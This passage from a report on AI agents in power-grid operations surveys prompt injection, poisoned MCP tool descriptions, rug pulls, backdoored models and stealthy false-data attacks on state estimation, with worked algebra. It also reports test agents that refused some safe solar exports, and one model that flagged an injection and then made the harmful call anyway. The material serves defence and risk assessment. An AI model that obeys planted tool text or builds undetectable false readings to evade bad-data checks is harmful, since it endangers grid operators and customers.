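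The Shade results need the most careful interpretation. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, and Anthropic regards the result as a stress test more than a forecast. In the stronger test, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives requests that a safety classifier flags as possible cybersecurity misuse. The classifier redirected about 64% of requests in this test, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A utility that buys Fable 5.1 could therefore be relying on Opus 4.8 to resist attacks in some inputs. It is unclear how often control-room text would trigger the switch.

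Real attackers have some disadvantages that these tests remove. Participants in the Gray Swan competition could see the conversation before they wrote the injection, and they knew which action the agent had to take. At Tarn Valley, an attacker would see little of the agent's response, and 200 strange work orders would attract attention. But the attacker could practise on the same commercial model elsewhere and submit only the version that worked best. Attacks developed against one model can also work on another. Anthropic's browser test used attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7, and some of them succeeded against Fable 5.1 when it had no safeguards.

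Smaller and older models tend to do worse. *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark that tested several such models among others, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average when a language model judged the results, and 15.4% when automatic checks were used. This matters for utilities that want to run a modest model on their own servers to keep grid data in-house. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has since begun listing results from a second version of its injection benchmark, so the September scores will soon be out of date.

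### Why filtering text gives no assurance

A filter inspects text before the model acts on it and blocks or flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. The argument that a filter cannot assure safety has five premises:

1. The agent has to read text that outsiders can write, such as contractors' notes and vendors' manuals.
2. Words alone don't reveal whether an instruction is legitimate. "Limit the park to 60 megawatts from 10 a.m." is an ordinary sentence in a genuine outage ticket and an attack in a forged one.
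3. An attacker can express the same instruction in an unlimited number of ways, including other languages, encodings and fictional stories.
4. A filter's measured success rate applies to the attacks in the test, but a real attacker can keep changing the text until something passes.
5. A single success may be enough to cause serious harm.

It follows that a filter can make attacks rarer without giving an operator any upper limit on how often they will succeed.

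The evidence for the third and fourth premises is good. The hidden instruction in the July 2025 demonstration was encoded, and in November veganmosfet got past GPT-5 partly by replacing the word "set". Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have easily bypassed defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Anthropic's injection detectors reduced the stronger Shade attacker's successful attempts by more than three-quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, down from 38.

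A utility has more control over the other premises. Tarn Valley could replace the notes field with a menu of equipment and two date boxes, leaving almost nowhere to write an instruction. Doing the same for a 300-page inverter manual would be much harder. Whether one successful injection is enough depends on the agent's tools. An injection that can only trigger an unnecessary power-flow study is mostly a nuisance.

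Grid engineers never have certainty and routinely work with failure rates. But equipment usually fails by accident, whereas an attacker searches for inputs that work. An attacker may also send one working text to many agents at once. Anthropic makes this point about email, where the same message can compromise every agent that summarizes it. If several utilities bought the same agent, their agents could fail together, which the N-1 rule does not cover.

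Filters are still worth having because they stop careless attacks and make others harder. But they don't protect well enough to justify giving an agent write access to equipment.

### Training models to resist injection

Developers also try to make the model itself more resistant. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, trained through self-play, that finds weaknesses so that the company can fix them before wider release. OpenAI then used such attacks to train GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of indirect injections that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about one-eighteenth as many succeeded.

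This is a large improvement, and it weakens any claim that models will always be as easy to manipulate as the six in the November 2025 demonstration. It also has an advantage over filtering, because the model can consider the user's task when judging a suspicious sentence. But the same model had an estimated 8.5% chance of failing within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The two results are consistent because the internal figure counts single queries, but the repeated-attempt figure is more relevant to a determined attacker.

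The main gap for a control room is that Gray Swan's scenarios involve coding, shopping, healthcare, finance and similar work. None of these results measure how a model treats a forged switching notice written in a grid operator's jargon (the section on action checks covers an experiment with injected notes on grid agents). Control rooms also depend on messages that legitimately call for quick action, and a model trained to distrust instructions in documents might disregard a genuine one. A utility would have to measure both errors on its own documents and repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

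### Separating instructions from data

A different approach is to design the system so that it limits the damage a model may do by following planted text. The best-known example is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues. CaMeL uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take. The other extracts facts from untrusted documents but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

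At Tarn Valley, the first model would turn the trader's request into a fixed plan: fetch the work orders, extract the line names and dates, look up the limits, calculate the bids and submit them. The model that reads the work orders could still be misled by the sentence in the notes, but its output would fill only the fields for line names and dates. The plan contains no curtailment step, so the attack fails however persuasive the wording. This protects much better than a filter because it doesn't depend on recognizing the attack.

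CaMeL works best when someone can specify the steps before the agent reads anything. This suits preparing bids but not diagnosing an unfamiliar disturbance, where the next step often depends on what the last alarm or field report contained. Designers can put branches in the plan for foreseeable cases, but if they let the agent write a new plan after reading a report, injected instructions in the report could shape that plan. CaMeL also relies on people to write its policies. If Tarn Valley's policy allowed text from any contractor to determine a curtailment, CaMeL would enforce that policy correctly and the attack could still succeed.

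*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tested a simpler barrier on a software model of the Greek transmission network. The language model can only propose actions. Separate software rejects tools that are not on an approved list, limits the number of steps and requires an operator's approval for any action with side effects. It also takes every number shown to the operator directly from the underlying calculation. These rules held in all 1,416 runs across four language models, including runs with adversarial requests and measurement data. When the researchers removed the barrier, the same model carried out the action without authorization in all 45 runs that should have needed approval.

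There were no failures in 1,416 runs, but the paper's confidence bound still allows for a true failure rate of about 0.2%. Engineers can at least inspect the rules, which are ordinary code. The larger gap is that Mylonas and colleagues' barrier doesn't separate instructions from data. Planted text could still influence which approved study the agent runs or how it explains the result, and an operator might then approve a harmful action because of that explanation. CaMeL has a similar weakness if its document-reading model writes a summary for a person, since planted text can make the summary misleading without any tool call.

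Neither design can verify that an extracted fact is true. If someone changes the date on a genuine outage ticket, CaMeL will enter the wrong date in the date field and calculate the bid from it. A policy could require confirmation for any value that comes from a ticket, but nearly all of Tarn Valley's bids depend on tickets, so staff would have to confirm almost every bid. Comparing the ticket with breaker positions from the EMS would be more practical, provided the attacker has not falsified those readings as well.

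## False measurements and corrupted records

An attacker can also mislead an agent by falsifying the data it relies on. Suppose one of the two lines to a Tarn Valley solar park is out of service, the other can carry 60 megawatts, and the park is producing 75. If an attacker alters the telemetry to show 58, the fictional utility's agent has no reason to curtail the park, and the line stays overloaded. The agent reasons correctly from a false measurement. Defences against prompt injection, including CaMeL, don't help because there is no planted instruction to stop.

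A single false reading often conflicts with others, such as the substation's own measurement of the same line, and control rooms have long tested for such conflicts. To pass these tests, an attacker has to falsify several readings together, so that the estimated state is wrong but looks consistent. This is called false data injection. The standard analysis is *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011), first published in shorter form in 2009.

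### How state estimation catches a bad reading

Liu and colleagues use a linear approximation of the grid, which engineers call the DC model:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of *m* meter readings and *e* is their errors. The *n* unknowns in *x* describe the state of the grid, which in this model means the voltage angles whose differences between nodes drive the flow of power. The matrix *H* has one row for each meter and one column for each unknown, and its entries come from the network's wiring and the electrical properties of its lines. A well-metered grid has more readings than unknowns, so the readings can partly be checked against each other.

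Weighted least squares finds the state that best fits all the readings:

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

The matrix *W* gives accurate meters more weight by dividing each squared mismatch by the variance of that meter's error. The residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, is the difference between the actual readings and those predicted from the best-fitting state. The software raises an alarm if the length of the residual exceeds a threshold, which engineers choose based on the rate of false alarms they will accept. If meter errors follow a normal distribution, the weighted sum of squared residuals follows a chi-square distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, so engineers can look up the threshold.

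### Why a coordinated change leaves no trace

Suppose an attacker adds a list of errors *a* to the readings. If *a* = *Hc* for some list *c*, the estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*, because (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W* multiplied by *Hc* is just *c*. The new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

which is the residual from before the attack. The false readings are exactly those the meters would have sent if the state had been different by *c*, so a stricter threshold doesn't help.

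A triangular network of three nodes gives a numerical example. One node is the reference, with an angle of zero, and the unknowns are the angles at the other two. All three lines are identical, in units where the flow on a line equals the difference in angle between its ends. Meters 1 and 2 measure the flows from the first and second of the other nodes to the reference, and meter 3 measures the flow from the first to the second. The rows of *H* are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), and the third reading should equal the first minus the second. The calculations in the table leave out ordinary meter errors and weight the meters equally.

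| Case | Readings | Estimated state | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.500, 0.200 | 0 |
| First reading raised by 0.1 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.567, 0.233 | 0.058 |
| First and third readings raised by 0.1 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.600, 0.200 | 0 |

When only the first reading changes, the estimator spreads the discrepancy across all three meters, so each reading differs from its estimated value by 0.033 and the residual has length 0.058. Whether this triggers an alarm depends on the meters' accuracy. If their errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, the test statistic is about 33, far above the threshold of 3.84 for a 5% false-alarm rate. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it is only 1.3, so even changing a single reading goes undetected. Changing the first and third readings together leaves no residual and moves the estimate by the full 0.1.

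An attacker could use any two of the three meters. Liu and colleagues prove that in a system with *m* meters and *n* unknowns, an attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters, whichever they are, can always construct an undetectable attack. In this example, *m* − *n* is 1. On a 300-node test network with 1,122 meters, an attacker would need more than 800 meters for that guarantee. An attacker who can choose the meters needs far fewer because each reading depends only on nearby nodes. In most cases, 10 meters were enough to put a chosen error into one chosen unknown.

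The operator can use the same algebra for defense. If the operator secures meters 1 and 2 against tampering, the first two entries of *a* must be zero. This forces *c* to be zero, so no undetectable attack is possible. In general, the operator needs to secure *n* meters that together determine the whole state.

### What an attacker has to know and control

Liu and colleagues concede that their attack is hard to carry out. The attacker has to know the network's current configuration, which changes with every maintenance job and fault and is normally known only inside the control centre. The attacker also has to alter readings either at the meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or on their way to the estimator. Experienced operators may notice that the result looks odd. An AI agent that leaked network models or outage tickets would make it easier for an attacker to learn the configuration.

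Control rooms also tend to use the full nonlinear equations, *z* = *h*(*x*) + *e*, rather than the DC model. According to the survey *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), attacks built on the DC model are more likely to set off the bad-data test. An exact attack on the nonlinear estimator needs *a* = *h*(*x̂* + *c*) − *h*(*x̂*), so the attacker must know the operator's estimate, which the survey considers difficult in practice. *Blending Data and Physics Against False Data Injection Attack* (2022) acknowledges that its assumptions about the attacker may be impractical in real-time operation, but keeps them to design a defence against the strongest opponent.

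That defence is a moving-target defence. Some defences of this kind change the electrical properties of lines so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose the operator adjusts the third line of the triangle so that its row in *H* becomes (1.2, −1.2). An attacker who still adds 0.1 to the first and third readings leaves a residual of 0.010 instead of zero. An operator whose meters have a standard deviation of 0.01 would probably miss that, so the adjustment has to be large or the meters very accurate.

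Keeping the network model secret may also give less protection than engineers have assumed. Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid*, simulated an attacker who has no network model and sees only the sensors they control. The attacker's software learns from past readings how power flows vary with voltages, then generates false readings that fit those patterns. On a 300-node network with sensors at 87 nodes, false readings from an attacker who controlled 9 sensor sites passed the chi-square test 82% of the time. The attack also evaded ten machine-learning detectors 84% of the time on average, and the strongest detector 74% of the time. The attacker still needs a history of readings from each compromised site and the ability to rewrite new ones.

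A wrong estimate causes physical harm only if it leads to a harmful action, and the best evidence suggests that attackers would find this difficult to achieve. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, tested attacks on a synthetic 2,000-node model of the Texas grid. The false data made demand appear to shift from some nodes to others so that the dispatch software would overload a chosen line. Although the attacker knew every detail of the control centre's programs, no line exceeded its limit in normal operation, because the N-1 rule had left too much spare capacity.

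The attacks caused overloads only if a particular second line also failed. They overloaded 8 of the 25 lines and transformers that were already closest to their limits after such a failure, mostly by less than 10%. One attack required control of measurements across more than 800 nodes. Chu and colleagues point out that someone able to disable the second line could cause a blackout more simply by disabling several lines.

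In a less reassuring case from Chu and colleagues, the operator's software showed that the grid would survive any single failure, when in fact one failure would have pushed a line to 112% of its limit. The attack had removed this N-1 margin without anyone knowing, and a storm could cause that failure. The researchers answer that line failures are rare and that an overloaded line takes time to heat up, which gives operators a chance to respond.

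Islam and colleagues measured errors in the estimate, not overloaded lines, so their attack doesn't overturn this result. The errors in estimated demand, added up across all nodes, averaged 22% of total demand. Hiding false data on a well-metered transmission grid looks easier than it did in 2011, but using it to cause physical damage still looks hard. False data can also move market prices without overloading anything, which the section on energy trading covers.

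### Local networks with few meters

Local distribution networks have much less of this protection. If the triangle loses its third meter, two readings remain for two unknowns. Every pair of readings then fits some state perfectly, so the residual stays at zero even when an attacker who controls one meter changes the estimate.

Real feeders, the local lines that run from a substation to customers, come close to this condition. A typical feeder has live measurements only at the main substation and a few remote points, according to *Bayesian Distribution System State Estimation with Flow Matching* (2026). Operators fill the gaps with pseudo-measurements, which are estimates of consumption based on past data or standard profiles. According to *Sensitivity Quantification for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026), these are usually the largest source of uncertainty in the result and can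 lead to overconfident decisions.

Solar and battery telemetry has a large influence on such a network because there is little other data to check it against. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) simulated a 123-node feeder with 26 solar systems. The solar power readings were accurate to about 1% of each system's rating, while the pseudo-measurements of demand had errors of about 30%. When the two disagree, the estimator therefore gives more weight to the telemetry and treats the difference as an ordinary error in the demand figure.

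Leverage measures this effect as the share of a change in a reading that appears in that reading's fitted value. In the triangle, each meter has a leverage of two-thirds, so raising one reading by 0.1 raises its fitted value by 0.067 and adds 0.033 to its residual. In Xia's feeder, the median leverage of the solar systems' power readings was 0.99, and the same change to a reading with that leverage would add about 0.001 to its residual.

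Xia then gave an attacker control of all the solar telemetry and full knowledge of the network model. The attack hid a coming voltage violation, and its largest change to any voltage reading was only 0.53% at the median. The chi-square statistic rose by a median of 0.9, far less than the increase of about 30 needed to trigger an alarm. An attacker who controlled only one aggregator's devices was easier to detect. These results come from one simulated feeder, but the attack worked because the feeder had too few meters, as most feeders do. A safety check that uses the same telemetry tends to approve the harmful action. The section on action checks examines this shared-evidence failure.

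### Innocent errors that look like tampering

The estimator also depends on the utility's records of the network, which determine *H* and may not match the actual network. Suppose a crew has replaced the third line in the triangle with one that carries a third more power for the same difference in angle, and nobody has updated the records. If the true state is still (0.50, 0.20), accurate meters report 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40. An attacker who raised the third reading by 0.1 on the old line would have produced the same three readings, and therefore the same residual of 0.058. No calculation on these readings can distinguish the two cases.

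Phase labels are a common source of such errors. Distribution lines carry power on three conductors, called phases, and most homes connect to only one. If the records place a rooftop solar system on phase A when it is on phase B, the model predicts a voltage rise on the wrong conductor. Smart meters may not reveal the mistake, because the utility uses the same records to decide which phase each meter is on.

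Xia measured how much damage such errors do. In each test, a group of curtailed solar systems sent a request to export more power. A conventional check then used the estimate, a power-flow model and bad-data tests to determine whether the voltage would stay within its limit. With correct records, the check wrongly approved 3% of the unsafe requests.

| Error in the records or settings | Unsafe requests approved |
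|---|---|
| A solar system recorded on the wrong phase | 42% |
| A branch line with 60% more impedance than recorded | 24% |
| A voltage regulator reported one step too low | 14% |
| An inverter's automatic voltage control switched off but recorded as on | 12% |
| A capacitor bank recorded as off when it was on | 0% |
| A section of the feeder switched to another supply point without a record | 0% |

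The rates would be lower in everyday operation, because Xia deliberately chose requests close to the voltage limit. The two errors at the bottom of the table were large enough for the bad-data tests to detect. However, with the switching error uncorrected, the check also refused every safe request, and with the capacitor error it refused 57% of them. A utility under pressure to connect more solar power might be tempted to loosen a check that refused so many safe requests.

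Xia concludes that a check has to handle both cases, because the evidence does not reveal intent. Altering records may suit an attacker better than faking telemetry, because a changed phase label stays in the database until someone verifies it in the field, whereas the attacker has to keep sending false readings for as long as the deception lasts.

### Forecasts and learned controllers

Demand forecasts have no equivalent of the residual test, because no physical law ties tomorrow's temperature to today's meter readings. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) described attacks on a forecast's input data that require no knowledge of the forecasting model. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) altered the temperatures given to a neural network that predicted Swiss demand. Changes of at most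 1°F, well within the normal error of a weather forecast, moved the prediction by more than 500 megawatts at some hours, and changes of up to 5°F moved it by more than 1,200. The attack worked about as well without access to the model's internals, and the altered temperatures still looked normal.

Later work found the same weakness in other uses and newer models. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) traced how false weather data could distort the plan for restoring a local network after an outage, when operators rely on forecasts of the demand they are about to reconnect. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes to the input also caused errors in forecasting models that apply language-model techniques to sequences of numbers, including the commercial TimeGPT.

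Ma and colleagues also proposed a detector that splits the input into two sets of alternating readings, makes a forecast from each and compares the forecasts. Genuine data should give similar forecasts, but an attacker tunes false data to the full sequence, so the two forecasts tend to differ.

*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also repairs suspicious data, so that the operator still gets a forecast. Its best detector scored above 0.91 out of 1 on F1, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. The repair step cut the error in the input by up to 83%. Both steps took at most 14.5 milliseconds, within the 16-millisecond limit that the paper takes from an industry standard. A separate language-model agent that reviewed equipment logs found 78% of attacks in a test dataset. This is progress since 2019, but the tests covered only two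 attack methods and assumed an attacker who did not know the detector's exact settings.

Learned controllers such as PNNL's HADREC can act on readings without an intervening forecast or study, so false readings can affect equipment directly. Islam and colleagues cite one attack on this kind of control that uses false measurements from distributed power supplies. Bahi and Masrur (2026) give more detailed evidence on how errors spread in *GridAnchor*, though they simulated mistakes, not attacks. Their system chains three learned programs: a forecaster, a state estimator and a dispatcher that controls batteries and solar output. Of 257 errors they inserted into the first two programs, only 3 led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions came from the dispatcher's own errors. In the worst case, a mistake in units pushed the voltage to 6.7% above nominal, past the 5% limit.

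An attacker would look for cases like those three. Bahi and Masrur's verification software also missed most messages that were out of date but internally consistent. An attacker can produce such messages by recording genuine readings and resending them later.

### Language models given false data

*Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2024) is often cited on this subject. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, whether each of 423 public messages described an incident at a renewable energy site. The models were right 89% to 94% of the time. When the researchers added a sentence to each message telling the model how to answer, accuracy fell to between 34% and 59%. They call this "bad data injection", but it is prompt injection, since the added text is an instruction.

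When the added sentence told the models to answer "no", all five missed every incident. Their 52% accuracy understates this failure, because "no" was the correct answer for the 52% of messages that did not describe an incident. The models are now old, and the September 2026 benchmark scores suggest that current ones would resist such a simple instruction much more often.

In Xia's experiments in November 2026, three current Claude models acted as agents that decided whether solar systems could export more power, while an attacker falsified the solar telemetry. A simple program that trusted the state estimate approved every unsafe request. The agents faced 174 unsafe requests and caused no violations. They had access to smart-meter readings and checked them in 89% to 100% of cases without being told to. When the meters showed higher voltages than the estimate, the agents reduced the request,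 refused it or referred it to a person.

An agent that reasons well can therefore avoid being misled by false telemetry if it has other evidence to consult. The agents were overly cautious, however, and allowed only 68% to 76% of the extra export that would have been safe. They had more trouble with wrong phase labels, which also distort how smart meter readings are interpreted. Out of 23 unsafe requests each, Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, caused 4 violations, Sonnet 5.5 caused 1 and Opus 5.5 caused none.

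The test conditions also favoured the agents. Xia's tools labelled the source of every reading, and the attackers did not adapt to the agents' checks or tamper with the smart meters. If a utility receives its meter readings and solar telemetry through the same vendor's cloud service, a single break-in could compromise both.

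## Compromised tools, vendors and credentials

An attacker who breaks into a vendor can do more than falsify readings, because vendors also supply tools that agents call and the software behind them. A tool compromise is an attacker's change to something an agent depends on, including its tools, stored records and model. Tool poisoning means tampering with a tool, its description or its output to make the agent misbehave. Many researchers use the term only for instructions hidden in a tool's description.

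### Five forms of compromise at Tarn Valley

Suppose Tarn Valley, the fictional utility, uses MCP to give its agent a free weather tool whose description has been poisoned with a false rule for filling in bids. The model reads that rule along with the other tool descriptions, so the agent might offer 6 megawatts instead of 60. The weather tool never has to run, and the log shows only the genuine bidding tool submitting a properly formatted bid.

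A tool with an accurate description can still return false output. If a power-flow tool reports that a line will carry 55 megawatts when the right answer is 75, the agent has no reason to curtail. Falsifying a tool's output may be easier for an attacker than false data injection, because the bad-data test covers meter readings and not the results of later studies. Running the same study on a second solver from an independent supplier would expose the error.

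A tool can turn malicious after someone has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. Staff could review Tarn Valley's bidding tool, find nothing wrong, and later receive an update that copies every bid to a competitor. The bids would still reach the market correctly, so the utility might notice only that it earns less.

An attacker can also corrupt the documents and notes an agent consults. Suppose a solar park rated at 100 megawatts is producing 80, and the agent has to reduce that to 60 because the power line can carry no more. The inverters expect a percentage of rated output, but an attacker has edited the manual to describe a percentage of current output. The agent calculates 60/80 and sends 75%, which limits the park to 75 megawatts. It then calculates 60/75 and sends 80%, which lets output rise back to 80 megawatts. Output keeps swinging between 75 and 80, and the line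 stays overloaded until an operator or a relay intervenes.

False notes in the agent's memory can do damage for longer. The false outage ticket described earlier cost Tarn Valley $6,000 on one day. If the agent saves a false note that the park has a permanent limit of 60 megawatts, the same loss could recur every sunny day until somebody deletes the note.

The fifth form is a tampered model or update. Xu and colleagues list backdoors among the threats that outside attackers pose to agents. A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, perhaps a phrase in a weather advisory, and then curtails a park's output. Ordinary acceptance tests would probably miss the backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

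### How often models obey a poisoned description

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of poisoned tool descriptions, *MCPTox*. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, added poisoned descriptions and tried 1,348 attacks on 20 models. An attack counted as successful only if the model called a genuine tool to do the harm. The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model refused less than 3% of the time. More capable models were often easier to attack because they followed instructions better.

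Wang and colleagues recorded which calls the models requested but did not check whether those calls caused harm. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran the calls and used a server to record whether an agent sent out a fake secret planted in a folder. They tested combinations of 45 attacks, 18 models and 12 frameworks (software packages that connect models to tools). Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of completed tests, and a second full run gave almost the same figure.

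That rate includes cases in which the agent only read the secret file or called a stand-in tool that could not send anything. The server received the secret in 255 cases, just under 3% of completed tests. The true rate of harm lies between the two figures, because many of the other attacks would have succeeded if the stand-in tool had worked.

Failure rates varied mostly by model. Claude Fable 5 failed in 0.4% of tests, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5%, GPT-5.5 in 12.4% and Amazon Nova Pro in 49.7%. Newer models are not always safer, as Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as Mistral Large 2. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those it identified the description as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. Monitoring a model's explanations is therefore no substitute for blocking the call.

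Attacks on the values that an agent passes to a tool, which for a grid agent include bids and set points, succeeded 51.9% of the time. Attacks on memory succeeded 11.5% of the time, but each test was a single exchange, so this figure gives little idea of how long a planted memory would last.

A utility can't use these results as a failure rate for its own agent. Shaikh and Montaruli mainly measured data theft, not harmful commands, and they based their attacks on published techniques that may have been in some models' training data. Their attacks also did not adapt to each model, unlike the Shade attacker's in the injection tests.

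*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) suggests that newer models resist only some tool-poisoning attacks. It compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with two older models. For attacks that relied on the wording of a tool's description, success rates were 13 to 18 percentage points lower with the newer models in three of five conditions. But when an attack only needed a planted tool to be present, the newer models still called that tool 94% to 100% of the time. *MCPSecBench* (2025) found that three agent applications could not tell a genuine tool from a fake one and seemed to choose between them at random.

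### Nobody checks the description

None of the 12 frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested inspects tool descriptions before passing them to the model. Nine had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it rejects a new tool with the same name as an existing one. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, mainly because its software rarely completed the outgoing call.

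Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organizations responsible for such software, and the organizations rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's development kit said responsibility lay with the application that reviews tool calls. LangChain replied that its library should pass descriptions on exactly as it receives them. Microsoft replied that its documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted.

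The companies have a reasonable case, since anyone who installs a malicious program can expect harm. But a utility can approve a safe tool and receive a harmful update months later, and a tool's description can affect other tools that the utility was right to trust. In practice, the rejections leave the utility to check for these problems itself.

### Vulnerable servers and real incidents

An attacker can exploit a badly secured genuine tool instead of writing a malicious one. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) identified 640 live MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and tested 414 of them. The tests found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, including flaws that let an outsider alter database queries. Of the tested servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way of granting an application limited access. Across all 640 servers, 687 tools could run operating-system commands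 without access controls.

A public server that offers only public data may not need a login, so the 91.8% figure overstates the danger. The sample also excludes servers inside company networks, where a utility would probably put anything connected to the grid. But the same programmers may build both kinds of server, using the same software packages. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 published MCP flaws in servers, client applications and development kits, most of them critical or high in severity. MCP's developers have improved the standard, but Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have adopted the changes.

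Public directories do little to screen out bad servers. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security firm OX found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 listed servers, some of which had expired web domains. Anyone who registers one of these domains could answer agents' calls in place of the original server.

The best-known rug pull involved postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email. According to the security firm Koi, which discovered the attack, 15 versions worked properly before one added line sent the attacker a copy of every email. The attacker had copied the code from the genuine Postmark project and published it under the same name. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the harmful version to 17 September 2025 and reports 1,643 downloads before its removal.

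TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) describes attackers who copied popular "skills", which are add-ons for agents, and later inserted code to steal credentials. One family of these skills was downloaded 1.7 million times, though a download does not necessarily mean a victim.

Some malicious servers don't involve the model at all. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) describes two that claimed to help users of cryptocurrency exchanges. They installed malware as soon as an agent application launched them, before the agent called any tool, so requiring a person to approve each call gave no protection.

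None of these incidents involved a grid, but they show that attackers already use this route when they expect to profit. A trading agent's credentials could be worth stealing for the same reason.

### Why energy companies let suppliers in

Owners of solar parks and batteries rarely maintain the software in their equipment. *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (2025) notes that inverters often come from overseas manufacturers and depend on them for support and software updates. The devices also stay in use for many years. One-way data transfer, which the section on limiting agents covers, would block remote repairs as well as attacks.

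*SUN:DOWN*, published by the security company Forescout in March 2025, explains that solar inverters aren't supposed to be reachable directly from the internet, but owners and vendors manage them through cloud services and phone apps. This gives each manufacturer's cloud service authority over a great many devices. Forescout examined six of the ten largest solar vendors and found 46 new vulnerabilities in the products of three: Sungrow, Growatt and SMA.

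Many of the flaws were missing permission checks. Some web services, for example, accepted requests for a customer's records from users who had no right to them. Other problems included passwords built into the software and firmware updates without a digital signature. Forescout says an attacker could have used such flaws to take control of a fleet of inverters, then changed their output or switched them on and off together. The attacker could also have threatened to do so and demanded a ransom.

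Forescout cites earlier research that losing 4.5 gigawatts would lower the European grid's frequency to 49 hertz, at which point operators must disconnect customers. Those 4.5 gigawatts are 1.7% of Europe's roughly 270 gigawatts of solar capacity. But an attacker can switch off only the power the panels are producing, so if they were running at a fifth of capacity, the attacker would need to control 8% of the total capacity. According to SecurityWeek, Forescout wrote that it can "hypothesize" such an effect on the grid. The section on outages covers how likely it is.

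The three vendors have fixed the 46 flaws, but similar ones keep appearing. Reversemode (2026) reported vulnerabilities in inverters from Siemens, Ingeteam and Fimer that affected tens of thousands of units, totaling tens of gigawatts. The known attacks have been smaller. The University of Pittsburgh's *Inverter-Based Security Threats to Solar Energy Resources* describes an incident, confirmed by the manufacturer in May 2024, in which attackers hijacked 800 solar monitoring devices in Japan for financial gain and did not disrupt the grid.

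These weaknesses would exist without AI, but an agent adds to the risk. Of the 93 older solar vulnerabilities that Forescout catalogued, 38% affected monitoring equipment and 25% affected cloud services, while only 15% affected inverters directly. An agent would often get its telemetry from the same monitoring and cloud systems, so an attacker who controlled them could mislead the agent as well as command the inverters. The agent also needs its own key to the vendor's cloud, and anyone who stole Tarn Valley's key could curtail its parks even if the cloud had no flaws.

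### Whose credentials the agent uses

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's account. It then has all of that person's permissions, including many that its task doesn't require. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes an administrator's workstation at the security company Corelight whose MCP servers made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall, in a week. Malicious code in any of those MCP servers would have had the same access.

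Letting an agent use a person's account also makes incidents harder to investigate. If Tarn Valley's agent used a trader's login, a strange bid at 3 a.m. would appear under the trader's name, and investigators could not tell whether the trader, the agent or a thief had placed it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists this kind of uncertainty among the main threats to agent systems. It proposes that software outside the model authorize each action and record the decision, but does not measure how well this works.

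Long-lived keys remain valid after someone leaks or steals them, and programmers sometimes accidentally publish them with their code. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers have used AI agents to search the code-sharing site GitHub for the keys of OAuth applications. Other agents then used the stolen keys to act inside the victims' systems. This automation leaves a company less time to notice a leak and cancel the key.

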